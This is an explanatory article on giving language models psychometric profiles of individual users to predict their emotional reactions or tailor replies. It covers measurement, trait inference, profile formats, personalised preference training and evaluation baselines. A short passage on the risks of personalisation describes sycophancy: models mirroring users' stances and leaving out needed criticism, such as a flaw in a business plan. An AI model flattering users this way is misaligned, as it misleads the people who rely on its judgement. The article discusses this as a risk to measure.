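# Personalising Language Models to Individual Users: Predicting One Person's Preferences and Emotional Responses from a Profile

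## What it means to predict one person's response from a profile

Personalising a language model means giving it information about one person so that it can predict their feelings, choices or judgements, or tailor its replies to them. This work draws on personality psychology and on research into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and preferences.

Two people in Britain might see the same Facebook post about a military standoff, and one who grew up during the Cold War might feel dread while the other feels little and scrolls on. A model is given the post and some facts about each reader, and its task is to predict which of them felt dread. Hu and Collier (2025), in *iNews*, gave models a similar task, using posts from British news outlets and readers who rated their reactions from 1 (very calm) to 7 (very active). Some of those readers later explained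 their reactions. One, who had lived through the Cold War, described a pit in the stomach at certain stories. Another said a working-class background had left them "kind of numb to some types of news".

A profile is whatever information a model receives about a particular reader, such as questionnaire scores, age, income, recent mood, past answers or a written summary. The psychometric profile is the part that comes from validated psychological questionnaires, meaning ones that researchers have checked for consistency and for whether they measure what they are supposed to. It includes a neuroticism score, for example, but not the reader's income.

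Here the model has to predict affect, a general term for felt emotion and mood. Psychologists commonly place affect on two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). Excitement is pleasant and activated, relaxation is pleasant and calm, distress is unpleasant and activated, and sluggishness is unpleasant and calm. The 1-to-7 scale above covers only arousal, so a 6 could come from a thrilled reader or a horrified one. Prior affect is the person's measured mood before the response to be predicted, in this case each reader's mood when the post appeared.

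### Traits and states

A trait describes how a person tends to think, feel and behave across time and situations. A state has the same kind of content but lasts only a short while, so an anxious person can have a calm afternoon. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which only 18 to 33 percent of the variation in momentary personality states was between people. The rest was within the same person, from one moment to the next, and even a perfect set of trait scores would leave most of it unexplained.

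The standard set of traits is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) measures them with 60 short statements, twelve for each trait. People rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

| Trait | "I am someone who…" (agreeing raises the score) | "I am someone who…" (agreeing lowers the score) |
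|---|---|---|
| Openness | Is curious about many different things | Has few artistic interests |
| Conscientiousness | Is dependable, steady | Tends to be lazy |
| Extraversion | Is talkative | Tends to be quiet |
| Agreeableness | Has a forgiving nature | Starts arguments with others |
| Neuroticism | Worries a lot | Is relaxed, handles stress well |

Some people agree with nearly anything, so each trait has six statements where agreeing raises the score and six where agreeing lowers it, which cancels out the habit. Soto and John also rename neuroticism "negative emotionality", because the older word sounds like a diagnosis, and openness "open-mindedness", because people outside psychology tend to hear "openness" as sociability.

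Researchers usually measure mood with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* (Watson, Clark and Tellegen, 1988) introduced. People rate twenty single words from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). Ten words form the positive scale ("enthusiastic", "alert", "proud") and ten form the negative scale ("nervous", "guilty", "irritable"). The same words measure a state when people rate how they feel "right now" and a trait when they rate how they feel "in general".

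Watson and colleagues had 101 students fill in each version twice, eight weeks apart. Scores for "right now" correlated with the later scores at 0.54 for positive affect and 0.45 for negative affect, compared with 0.68 and 0.71 for "in general". People who rate a longer period are in effect averaging over many occasions, which makes their answers more stable. Momentary scores were still partly stable, because a person's mood at any moment partly reflects their usual level. Watson and colleagues also say that the trait versions of the two scales roughly correspond to extraversion and neuroticism, so a profile with both Big Five scores and a mood score probably contains less separate information than its length suggests.

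There is a trap in the names of the scales. "Positive affect" in PANAS means energetic engagement, and neither "happy" nor "calm" is among the twenty words. LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, explain the geometry: the PANAS scales come from turning the valence and arousal axes by 45 degrees. Writing v for valence and a for arousal, the idealised versions are

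positive affect = (v + a)/√2

negative affect = (a − v)/√2

Someone contented and not stirred up (v = 1, a = 0) then gets the same positive-affect value, about 0.71, as someone wide awake who feels neither good nor bad (v = 0, a = 1). The second score is needed to tell them apart. LaRowe and colleagues sampled 140 empirical articles from 14 leading journals and found signs that psychologists had misread the rotated scheme in more than half of the articles that relied on it. A language model trained on such literature could easily interpret a low positive-affect score as sadness when the person was only sleepy.

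### Why one person is harder to predict than an average

Say five readers rate a post 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 for arousal, an average of 4.2. A model that answers 4 is close to the average, but it is exactly right for only one reader and misses by an average of 1.4 points. It is also within one point for three of the five, so a model can score respectably on that measure without any information about the individual readers. Hu and Collier give the same warning about their own data, where always guessing the population mean would probably land within one point about as often as the unpersonalised models did.

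A single rating can be divided into four parts: the typical reaction to the post, the reader's general tendency to rate high or low, that reader's particular response to that post, and momentary noise. Averaging over many readers shrinks the last three towards zero, but they make up most of what a prediction for one reader has to account for. A trait score mainly helps predict the general tendency, and prior affect may explain some of what otherwise looks like noise. The particular response is hard to predict because it depends on what the post means to that reader.

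People's emotional responses to the same news differ considerably. Hu and Collier found that readers roughly agreed on whether a story was bad news (valence) but agreed far less on how much it stirred them (arousal). On a standard index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.468 for valence and 0.145 for arousal.

Bauditz and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such differences. People encounter different situations, and they also interpret the same situation differently. In their example, two commuters sit in the same traffic jam, one frustrated and trapped, the other calmly listening to music. To isolate the second reason, they put 189 people through standardised online group discussions, so that everyone faced much the same circumstances. Participants' momentary states still varied with how they perceived the situation, though the effects were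 small to medium. Similarly, the two readers of the Facebook post see the same text, so a model needs information from their profiles to predict how their responses will differ.

### Forecasting a reaction and adapting a reply

Models can use a profile in two easily confused ways. A predictor forecasts what a given person will answer, feel or choose, while a personalised assistant adapts its replies to the user's profile. The assistant can use a predictor to estimate how the user would react to each of several draft replies, then send the one with the best predicted reaction.

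Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe the assistant's task formally. An ordinary language model produces text one word at a time, choosing each word with a probability that depends on the words before it, p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎). In a personalised model, that probability also depends on the user, p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ stands for user i. A predictor can work from the same information, but it produces a forecast, which researchers can check against what the person later reports. They can't check a reply this way, because a user may like a reply that serves them badly, and Kirk and colleagues do not assume that a personalised model delivers what its user would endorse on reflection.

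### The argument over fitting models to individuals

Developers have mostly aligned each language model the same way for all its users. A company writes guidelines, a small pool of paid raters (typically fewer than 100, according to Kirk and colleagues) judges the outputs, and hundreds of millions of people get the resulting defaults. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and argue that deciding which values a model should follow also means deciding whose values it should follow. They give the example of WebGPT, an early web-searching model from OpenAI, which favoured Western and American reference points when its makers asked it what a wedding looks like. If no single set of defaults can suit everyone, one alternative is to fit the model to each person. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), the first version of the argument, assumed that such personalised models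 would arrive in the near future. By the time of the 2024 version, ChatGPT could remember personal details from earlier conversations.

A model personalised to its user needs fewer prompts to reach the right answer and can match the length, tone and difficulty the user prefers. It can also keep track of useful facts, such as what a pupil has already learned or how much financial risk a saver can tolerate. Users gain some control over how the model behaves, which would otherwise be fixed. Kirk and colleagues expect particular benefits for people whom the defaults serve poorly, such as speakers of minority dialects and people with disabilities that affect communication.

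Many of the risks of personalisation come from the same features as its benefits. People may rely too heavily on a model because it is useful, and may confide too much in one that seems to understand them. A model may sort people into categories they never agreed to, which is a clear concern when the profile consists of trait scores. The risks also depend on how the model gets its information. Profiling and invasion of privacy are more likely when it infers traits silently from conversation, while asking users to rate replies is more likely to limit them to what they already like. Across society, people may end up in separate information bubbles, and persuasion may exploit intimate knowledge of its targets.

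Kirk and colleagues do not rank these effects by likelihood or severity, and much of their evidence comes from social media, search engines and recommender systems rather than language models. Their list is a good guide to what to measure, but it isn't enough to determine whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits on personalisation, none of which may override the one above it. The law comes first and prohibits some things for everyone, such as tuning a model to produce child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Next, each company or developer community sets its own restrictions on lawful but contested behaviour; one might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions. Users decide the rest, including reading level, style and what the model remembers. Kirk and colleagues connect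 these limits to old disputes in political philosophy, including the one over John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they like so long as they harm no one else.

That principle works well for hateful or dangerous output but badly for flattery. A flattering reply breaks no law, probably breaches no content policy, and first harms the person who asked for it. Unless a company chose to restrict flattery, it would fall in the tier where users can choose freely.

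This failing is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user when the situation calls for correction or independence. Kirk and colleagues observe that language models already mirror the assumptions and stances in a user's prompt, and they list this mirroring among the ways that personalisation could reinforce a person's existing beliefs. A profile may reveal far more opinions than a single prompt, along with how badly the person takes criticism. A model with a profile therefore has more to mirror, though experiments are needed to show whether it does so. A model can adapt to someone without being sycophantic. If a user who scores high on neuroticism asks whether a seriously flawed business plan is sound, for example, the model can explain the flaw gently, but leaving it out would be sycophantic.

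Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether a profile improves predictions about one person beyond a good guess at the average, whether having the profile makes an assistant too agreeable, and on what terms anyone may collect it.

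## Building the profile and giving it to the model

### What to collect

People can finish the shortest Big Five questionnaires in a minute or two. The BFI-10 has only two statements per trait, compared with twelve in the BFI-2. The BFI-2 also comes in 15-item and 30-item versions, and the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection of statements, offers inventories of 50, 120 and 300 items. With more statements per trait, one careless answer affects the score less, and the questionnaire can measure narrower characteristics within each trait. But people get bored with long questionnaires and answer carelessly.

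Mood is harder to measure because it changes. A single PANAS rating taken just before someone reads a post is the right measure of prior affect, but it is noisy, and it helps to know the person's usual mood as well. A negative-affect score of 25, on a scale from 10 to 50, can be normal for one reader and unusually high for another, and a model can't distinguish these cases from the latest score alone.

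Brief spoken diaries may be able to replace repeated questionnaires. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, language models rated people's psychiatric symptoms from a few minutes of recorded speech. The ratings correlated with self-reports both between people and from day to day, at 0.42 on average. Close friends, relatives and clinicians agree with people's self-reports about as well (0.43 to 0.45). Symptoms aren't the same as everyday mood, so this is only indirect evidence that diaries could supply prior affect.

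A profile can also contain past responses, such as the ratings a reader gave to earlier posts. These are closest to what the model has to predict, and they show whether someone tends to give high ratings. A model can instead infer traits from what a person has written or said, which takes no effort from them and may happen without their knowledge.

### How noise hides a relationship

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. It runs from 0 to 1. Psychologists often estimate it from internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to a scale's statements agree with one another, or from how closely people's scores match when they take the scale again later. The second method is misleading for a momentary mood scale, because a person's mood may have changed between the two tests.

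Noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them. The attenuation formula gives the size of the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between neuroticism and distress at bad news is 0.40, and the reliabilities are 0.60 for the trait questionnaire and 0.70 for the distress rating. Measurement error then lowers the observed correlation to 0.40 × √(0.60 × 0.70), or about 0.26. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so it appears to be about 7 percent when it is actually 16 percent.

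A longer questionnaire recovers some of this. If a questionnaire with reliability ρ is made k times as long, the standard (Spearman–Brown) estimate of its new reliability is kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Going from two statements to twelve comparable ones would raise the reliability from 0.60 to 0.90. The observed correlation would then rise to 0.32, which is 10 percent of the variance. The gain is modest for six times as many questions because the noise in the distress rating remains. Even a model that predicted each reader's true distress exactly would have an expected correlation of no more than √0.70, about 0.84, with the readers' ratings.

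The formula assumes that the noise in the two measures is unrelated. But someone who favours high numbers will use them for both the mood questionnaire and the post, which raises the observed correlation.

*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the reliability of questionnaire answers from people and from models. The data came from 816 Chinese adults who had completed a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine others, covering traits and states such as stress, anxiety and resilience. Models were given one person's 20 answers and filled in the other nine questionnaires as that person. Average internal consistency was 0.75 for the people and 0.87 for the models. The correlations between scales were also too strong in the models' answers, by a factor of about 1.4 for Gemini 2.5. Adding random noise to a model's predictions made the correlations less exaggerated,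 which supports Liu and colleagues' view that the models' answers lack the errors people make when they misread a question or lose interest. Researchers who treat such simulated answers as data will therefore overestimate how much personality explains.

### Inferring traits from speech and writing

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Of the 555 people interviewed, 518 completed the BFI-10 in the same session. GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model read the transcripts and predicted each person's scores without being given any examples. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was no higher than 0.25 for any trait, and the highest for a single statement was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". Most predictions were within one point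 of the person's own score, but they were barely better than guessing on a measure that discounts chance agreement.

The predictions were nonetheless very stable. Across three runs of GPT-4o mini, agreement between runs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for the five traits, but a model can give the same wrong score every time. Asking the models to reason step by step before scoring did not raise the correlations. With 100 words of transcript, most correlations were below 0.06. They peaked at about 0.22 with 1,000 words, and the full transcript did no better.

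The questions people answer may matter more than how much they talk. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each participant, four per trait. For neuroticism, for example, it asked about a recent mistake and how the person had handled it. A separate model then scored the transcripts. The table compares the correlations from this study with those from *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4.1 mini scored the 518 stress interviews, given only a scoring instruction.

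| Trait | Stress interviews, 518 people | Guided chat, 33 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Neuroticism | 0.07 | 0.44 |

With only 33 participants, the 0.38 for agreeableness is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. The models and questionnaires also differed, so the better questions may not fully explain the result. Participants rated the chat-based and questionnaire-based profiles equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, even though the personality scores in the two profiles agreed only moderately. People's sense that a profile fits them is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy.

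There is better evidence for simple prompting. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score personality from people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as ratings by people who know the person usually do, and the average of all seven models agreed best. Averaging cancels some of each model's peculiarities, and free-flowing thoughts may reveal more than answers about a stressful event. Nobody has run both kinds of text through the same models, so the reason for the gap is unknown.

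Training on labelled examples also helps. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) reused the same 518 interviews and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80 percent of them, continuing its training on transcripts paired with true scores. The better of two training runs reached 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness on the remaining 20 percent. Results for extraversion varied between runs, and openness remained hard to predict. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise reports that agreement rose with customisation and that prompting without training did worst.

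A correlation of 0.718 with a two-statement scale is surprisingly high. If the scale's reliability were 0.60, the highest correlation to expect would be 0.77. The test group had only about 104 people. The interviews came from five studies of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, survivors of injury or trauma, students and other local adults, and each study asked different questions. A fine-tuned model might have learned to identify which study a person was in and predict that group's average. Testing it on a sixth group would show how much of the correlation remains.

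These errors compound. If a trait correlates at 0.40 with a reaction, and the inferred trait score correlates at 0.25 with the trait, then unless the text carries other useful clues, the inferred score will correlate at only about 0.10 with the reaction and explain 1 percent of its variance.

### Scores, answers, summaries and examples

Once the information exists, someone has to put it into a form the model can use. Here is one invented reader's profile in four formats.

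| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | Openness 3.8, conscientiousness 3.2, extraversion 2.1, agreeableness 3.9, neuroticism 4.3 (range 1–5). Mood now: positive affect 21, negative affect 27 (range 10–50). |
| Questionnaire answers | Worries a lot: 5. Is relaxed, handles stress well: 2. Is talkative: 2. Tends to be quiet: 4. |
| Written summary | A quiet, considerate person who worries easily and dwells on bad news. Somewhat tense today. |
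| Few-shot examples | Arousal ratings for earlier posts. Rail strike: 3. Missing child: 6. Local election: 2. Now predict: military standoff. |

Raw scores are compact but easy to misread. An openness score of 3.8 looks high on a scale with a midpoint of 3, but *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports a human average of 3.98, so this reader is slightly below average. Adding a percentile would remove the ambiguity. Questionnaire answers keep more detail, but half of the BFI-2 statements are scored in reverse, and the model has to recognise which ones. A summary is easy to use but can include unsupported guesses, such as that the reader "dwells on bad news", which nothing in the invented scores shows. Few-shot examples, which are earlier responses for the model to generalise from, require no psychological theory, but three examples give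 the model little basis for predicting the response to a post unlike any of them.

Liu and colleagues compared some of these formats. Models predicted best with both the 20 answers and a summary, next best with the answers alone, and worst with the summary alone. A model had written each summary from the same answers, so the summary added no new facts about the person and presumably helped by spelling out how to interpret them. The models' reasoning showed that they identified the right traits for a prediction but could not tell which answers within a trait mattered most. They may therefore leave much of the extra detail in the individual answers unused.

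How to organise a person's past answers becomes a bigger question when there are hundreds of them. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, studied digital twins, which are predictors built to answer new questions as a specific real person would. They used 100 people from a dataset in which each person had answered 500 questions. A model turned each person's survey transcript into a profile with three parts: Background (who the person is and what they know and believe), Decision procedure (how they reason), and Evaluation (what they value, including their tastes, budget and attitude to risk). Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, then predicted answers left out of the transcript. Of the 120 scored items, 80 came from experiments on cognitive biases, and 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a stated price, such as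 a pack of chicken strips for $11.96.

The structured profile beat the raw transcript by 1.27 percentage points with nano and 1.19 with mini. To find out why, Ye and colleagues changed one feature at a time:

- Against a free-form profile of the same length, the structured one was 1.05 points better with nano. With mini the lead was 0.57 points, too small to distinguish from chance.
- Deleting the section headings made no detectable difference.
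- Letting the profile-writing model speculate more freely about the person made no detectable difference either.
- Adding the Evaluation part to the other two raised accuracy by 1.44 points with nano and 1.22 with mini.

So the content of the profile mattered more than its layout. The content that helped resembled what was being tested, since the Evaluation part drew on what people had said they would pay for other things. Almost all of the Evaluation part's benefit came from the pricing items, which made up a third of the score. When Ye and colleagues gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, only mini's advantage over the raw transcript remained statistically significant. On two questions about sunk costs, the Evaluation part reduced accuracy by 7 points with nano and 11 with mini. A developer should choose a profile's content to suit the particular prediction, and shouldn't expect much from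 rearranging it.

### When the model already has the scores

A model might fail with a profile because the profile is poor or because the model can't act on a good one. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, separated these possibilities using data from 125 Facebook users who had each shared their Big Five scores and at least 25 posts. GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) answered the BFI-2 as each user, and the researchers turned the answers into trait scores. In one condition the models received the user's posts, and in another they received only the user's actual Big Five scores.

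For comparison, the models also filled in the questionnaire with no information about anyone. The three simpler baselines were the midpoint, the population average, and a random draw from the population's distribution. Di Cursi and colleagues treat the random draw as their main baseline, but it is a lenient one. If scores follow a bell curve, its average error is about 41 percent larger than that of always guessing the population average.

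The posts helped only sometimes. On openness, the random draw had an average error of 0.68 points, while GPT-4's was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them. Gemma's was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without, so it beat the random draw even with no information about the user. Some gains on other traits were larger. Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68 when it had the posts and answered the whole questionnaire at once. No model improved consistently across traits, and longer samples of a user's writing did not reliably reduce the error.

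The average errors also hid differences between users. GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50, but its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Across models and traits, predictions were generally best for people near the middle and worse at one or both ends.

Supplying the true scores should have made this easy, because a model given a neuroticism score of 4.5 could reproduce it by answering half of the neuroticism statements with 5 and half with 4, flipping the numbers for reverse-scored statements. GPT-4 came reasonably close for extraversion and neuroticism, beating the baselines for low, middle and high scorers. Its advantage was less clear for the other three traits. The small models often did well for middle scorers but stayed close to the baselines for low scorers, high scorers or both.

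Di Cursi and colleagues did not test why answers drift towards the middle, and there may be several causes. When a model works from posts, some drift is justified because it reduces prediction error. If the evidence in the posts correlates at 0.5 with a trait, the predictions with the smallest squared error are, on average, only a quarter (0.5²) of the way from the population mean to a person's true score. With a mean of 3, people whose true score is 5 would get an average prediction of 3.5. This can't explain the drift when the model has the exact scores.

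Simple mistakes could pull extreme scores towards the middle, because an error at the end of a five-point scale can only go inwards. Reversed statements make this worse. If a model ignored the reversal and answered 5 to all twelve statements for someone with a score of 5, six answers would count as 5 and six as 1, for an average of 3.

A model's own tendencies could also affect its errors, and they don't always pull its answers towards the middle of the scale. *Effects of personality steering* gave the Big Five Inventory to three OpenAI models without assigning them a persona. GPT-4o averaged 4.68 on openness and 1.98 on neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.98 and 3.04. A pull towards high openness would fit GPT-4's small errors for very open users and large errors for the least open.

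The four models that Di Cursi and colleagues tested are far behind the current best, which may follow a stated profile more faithfully. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 received people's personality scores and produced questionnaire results that correlated above 0.90 with the real ones. A high correlation is not enough to show that a model follows the profile faithfully, because the model could rank people perfectly and still give them all scores between 2.8 and 3.2.

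### Training a model on individual people

A profile can also be used to change how the model itself works, rather than only adding text to its prompt. In *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025) adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Their method uses one person's answers to a 120-item questionnaire to find the components whose activity best tracks those answers, then shifts that activity by a fitted amount. The adjusted model is meant to answer further personality questions as the person did. Zhu and colleagues report that their method matched people's answers better than a standard training method and took about a fifth of the time.

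Personalised direct preference optimisation (P-DPO) serves the other use, adapting an assistant's replies. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies. For a prompt x, someone has preferred reply y₁ to reply y₂. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the model in training. Each reply gets a score for how much more likely training has made it:

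s(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The constant β controls how far the model may stray from its starting point. DPO then minimises

−log σ(s(y₁) − s(y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. At the start both scores are 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred reply eight times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. The difference in scores is then 0.1 × log 16, about 0.28, the probability is 0.57 and the loss is 0.56.

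This kind of training doesn't identify who made each choice. Li and colleagues prove that when people disagree about the same pair of replies, it amounts to a majority vote. For example, if 70 percent of users like long answers and 30 percent like short ones, the model gives everyone long answers.

P-DPO adds a learned representation of each user, e. It consists of a few "soft tokens" (ten in these experiments), which are lists of numbers that take the place of words at the start of the prompt. Nobody writes them, and nobody can read them. In the simplest version each user's representation is a shared part plus a personal offset, eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model uses 4,096 numbers per token, so each offset needs 40,960 numbers, far more than a few dozen choices can pin down. The alternative is

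eᵢ = V · wᵢ

where V holds a small set of representations shared by all users and wᵢ holds one user's weights on them. With ten shared representations, the model learns just ten numbers about each person. Someone might turn out to be mostly like the first pattern, with a little of the fourth.

Training then goes as follows:

1. Take one recorded choice: the prompt, the preferred reply, the rejected reply and the user's identity.
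2. Put that user's soft tokens in front of the prompt, followed by any written profile, and compute the DPO loss.
3. Compute the loss again for the same choice, using the generic tokens e₀ in place of the user's own.
4. Combine the two losses, and adjust the model and the user representations together to reduce the total.
5. Repeat for all the recorded choices of all users.

With u for the actual user and u₀ for the generic one, the full objective is to minimise the average of

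−[α log σ(s(y₁; u) − s(y₂; u)) + (1 − α) log σ(s(y₁; u₀) − s(y₂; u₀))]

where s(y; u) is the earlier score with the user's representation in the prompt. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between fitting individuals and learning what users have in common. A new user starts with e₀, plus a written profile if one exists, and gets roughly what an ordinary DPO model would give.

Li and colleagues first tried this on ten raters of text summaries. They set seven to always prefer the longer summary and three the shorter. Without being told anyone's preference, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues count this as correct, and by the objective it is, since the shortest possible summary contains no words. But it also shows that training can extend a preference too far. The three raters had only ever chosen the shorter of two real summaries,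 and an empty summary is no use to anyone.

A more realistic test used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated models' replies. P-DPO's replies beat ordinary DPO's in 62 to 66 percent of comparisons, even though both models had the users' written profiles. That suggests the learned representation added something the users had not put into words. But there were only 76 comparisons, from 20 users. A tie also counted as a win for both sides, so the true margin is smaller than it looks. GPT-4o judged the replies by playing the part of each user, whereas *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later went back to the real people.

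## How to test whether the profile improved the prediction

Suppose a model receives a reader's profile and predicts that reader's arousal ratings with an average error of 0.9 points. The error could be small because the profile helped, because most ratings are near the middle of the scale, because the model guesses well without a profile, or because any worked examples would have improved its answers. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing the model with simpler predictors.

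### What to compare the model with

| Comparison | Where its predictions come from | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | The same model, told nothing about the person | The model's default guesses were already this good |
| Population average | Other people's typical answer to the same item | The predictions were merely typical |
| Demographics only | The same model, told only age, sex, income and the like | The gain came from differences between groups |
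| Another person's profile | The same model with someone else's profile | Any profile would have helped as much |
| The person's own average | Their mean answer to earlier items | The model only learned whether they rate high or low |
| The person's last recorded state | Their latest rating or mood, carried forward | The model only learned how they felt last time |

The best single guess to use for everyone in a population depends on the scoring rule. The mean gives the smallest squared error, the median gives the smallest absolute error, and the most common answer gives the most exact matches. A study that uses the wrong one compares its model with a weaker baseline, which makes the model look better than it should.

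To test whether a person's own profile improved the prediction, researchers replace it with someone else's and score the new predictions against the original person's answers. They keep the model, the instructions and the amount of text the same. This swap is useful because a model given one person's past ratings also learns how people in general use the scale, and it could learn much of that from anyone's ratings.

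He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, ran this control with trained raters who compared pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the first, the second or "neutral". Models saw one to eight of a rater's earlier judgments and predicted new ones. On helpfulness, accuracy was 0.515 with the rater's own examples and 0.471 with other raters' examples. With no examples, it was 0.496 on a slightly larger set of items. Other raters' examples had apparently lowered accuracy, so the 4.4-point gap overstates how much the rater's own examples helped. A fair test therefore needs to compare the real profile with both a swapped profile and an empty one.

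The gain also depends on whose profile the model receives. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks such as tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines. It measured how much a profile raised the log-probability of the person's real response, compared with no profile. The person's own records raised it by 0.041 per token (a word or part of one), another user's records on similar matters by 0.024, and a random user's records by 0.012. The similar user's records produced nearly 60 percent of the gain from the person's own, so swapping them in is a much harder control than a random swap.

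Emotion prediction shows a similar pattern. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to predict how people felt from their short essays and lists of feeling words. A model's valence predictions correlated at 0.647 with a person's own ratings when it was given 15 examples from that person, and at 0.629 when the 15 examples came from assorted other people.

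The person's own average is often the hardest comparison to beat. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, used phone-location data to predict people's daily stress and happiness. Their models did much better than the population average, but no better than assuming that each person felt the way they usually did. For whether a student was stressed on a given day, the model was wrong 29.09 percent of the time and the personal guess 29.19 percent. About 77 percent of the studies they reviewed had not made this comparison. DeMasi and colleagues propose reporting, for each person,

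user lift = error of the person's own average − error of the model

A positive lift means the model did better. If the model adds nothing, a person's lift is about as likely to be negative as positive. Researchers can therefore flip the signs of people's lifts at random many times and count how often the average lift is at least as large as the one they observed.

A user's last answer can be a stronger benchmark than their past average. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* compared simple predictors on seven health-app datasets. The last answer was the best simple predictor in four datasets, and the past average was best in the other three. Untuned machine-learning models sometimes did no better than these predictors. *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* used both kinds of benchmark, with the last two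 days' mood in place of the last answer.

This comparison is essential when the target is a change in mood. Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026), in *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting*, predicted how people's ratings would change between one entry and the next. A predictor that used only the last rating reached correlations of 0.615 for valence and 0.670 for arousal, while a model that used the text reached 0.316 and 0.284. The simple predictor does well partly because an unusually high rating will probably be followed by a lower one. Even if successive ratings were independent draws from one distribution, the last rating would predict the change with a correlation of 0.71.

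### What the measures capture

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the prediction and the real answer. Exact accuracy is the share of predictions that are exactly right, and within-one accuracy is the share that are no more than one point off.

Two correlations measure how well the predictions rank emotional responses. For each post, the correlation across people measures whether readers with higher predictions gave higher ratings. For each reader, the correlation within a person measures whether posts with higher predictions received higher ratings. Researchers average the first correlation over posts and the second over readers.

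Suppose Ana and Ben rate four posts for arousal.

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Post's average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

One predictor predicts the post's average for both readers. Another predicts the reader's own average for every post. A third starts with the reader's average and adds the difference between the post's average and the overall average of 3.5. Ana's average is 5 and post 2's average is 4.5, so the third predictor gives 5 + (4.5 − 3.5) = 6.

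| Measure | Post's average | Reader's own average | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact accuracy | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Within-one accuracy | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Correlation within a person | 1 | None | 1 |
| Correlation across people | None | 1 | 1 |

The post's average is off by 1.5 points every time, but it ranks the posts perfectly for both readers. The reader's own average has a third of the error, but it can't rank the posts because it predicts the same value for all of them. The correlation is then undefined, shown here as "None", though researchers often count it as zero.

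Combining all eight ratings into a single correlation would hide this failure. Predicting each reader's own average would score 0.90, because it separates Ana's high ratings from Ben's low ones, and would explain 82 percent of the variance. That figure is realistic, since DeMasi and colleagues found that people's own averages explained over 80 percent of the variance in some mood measures. Noor and colleagues therefore report performance between people and within people separately.

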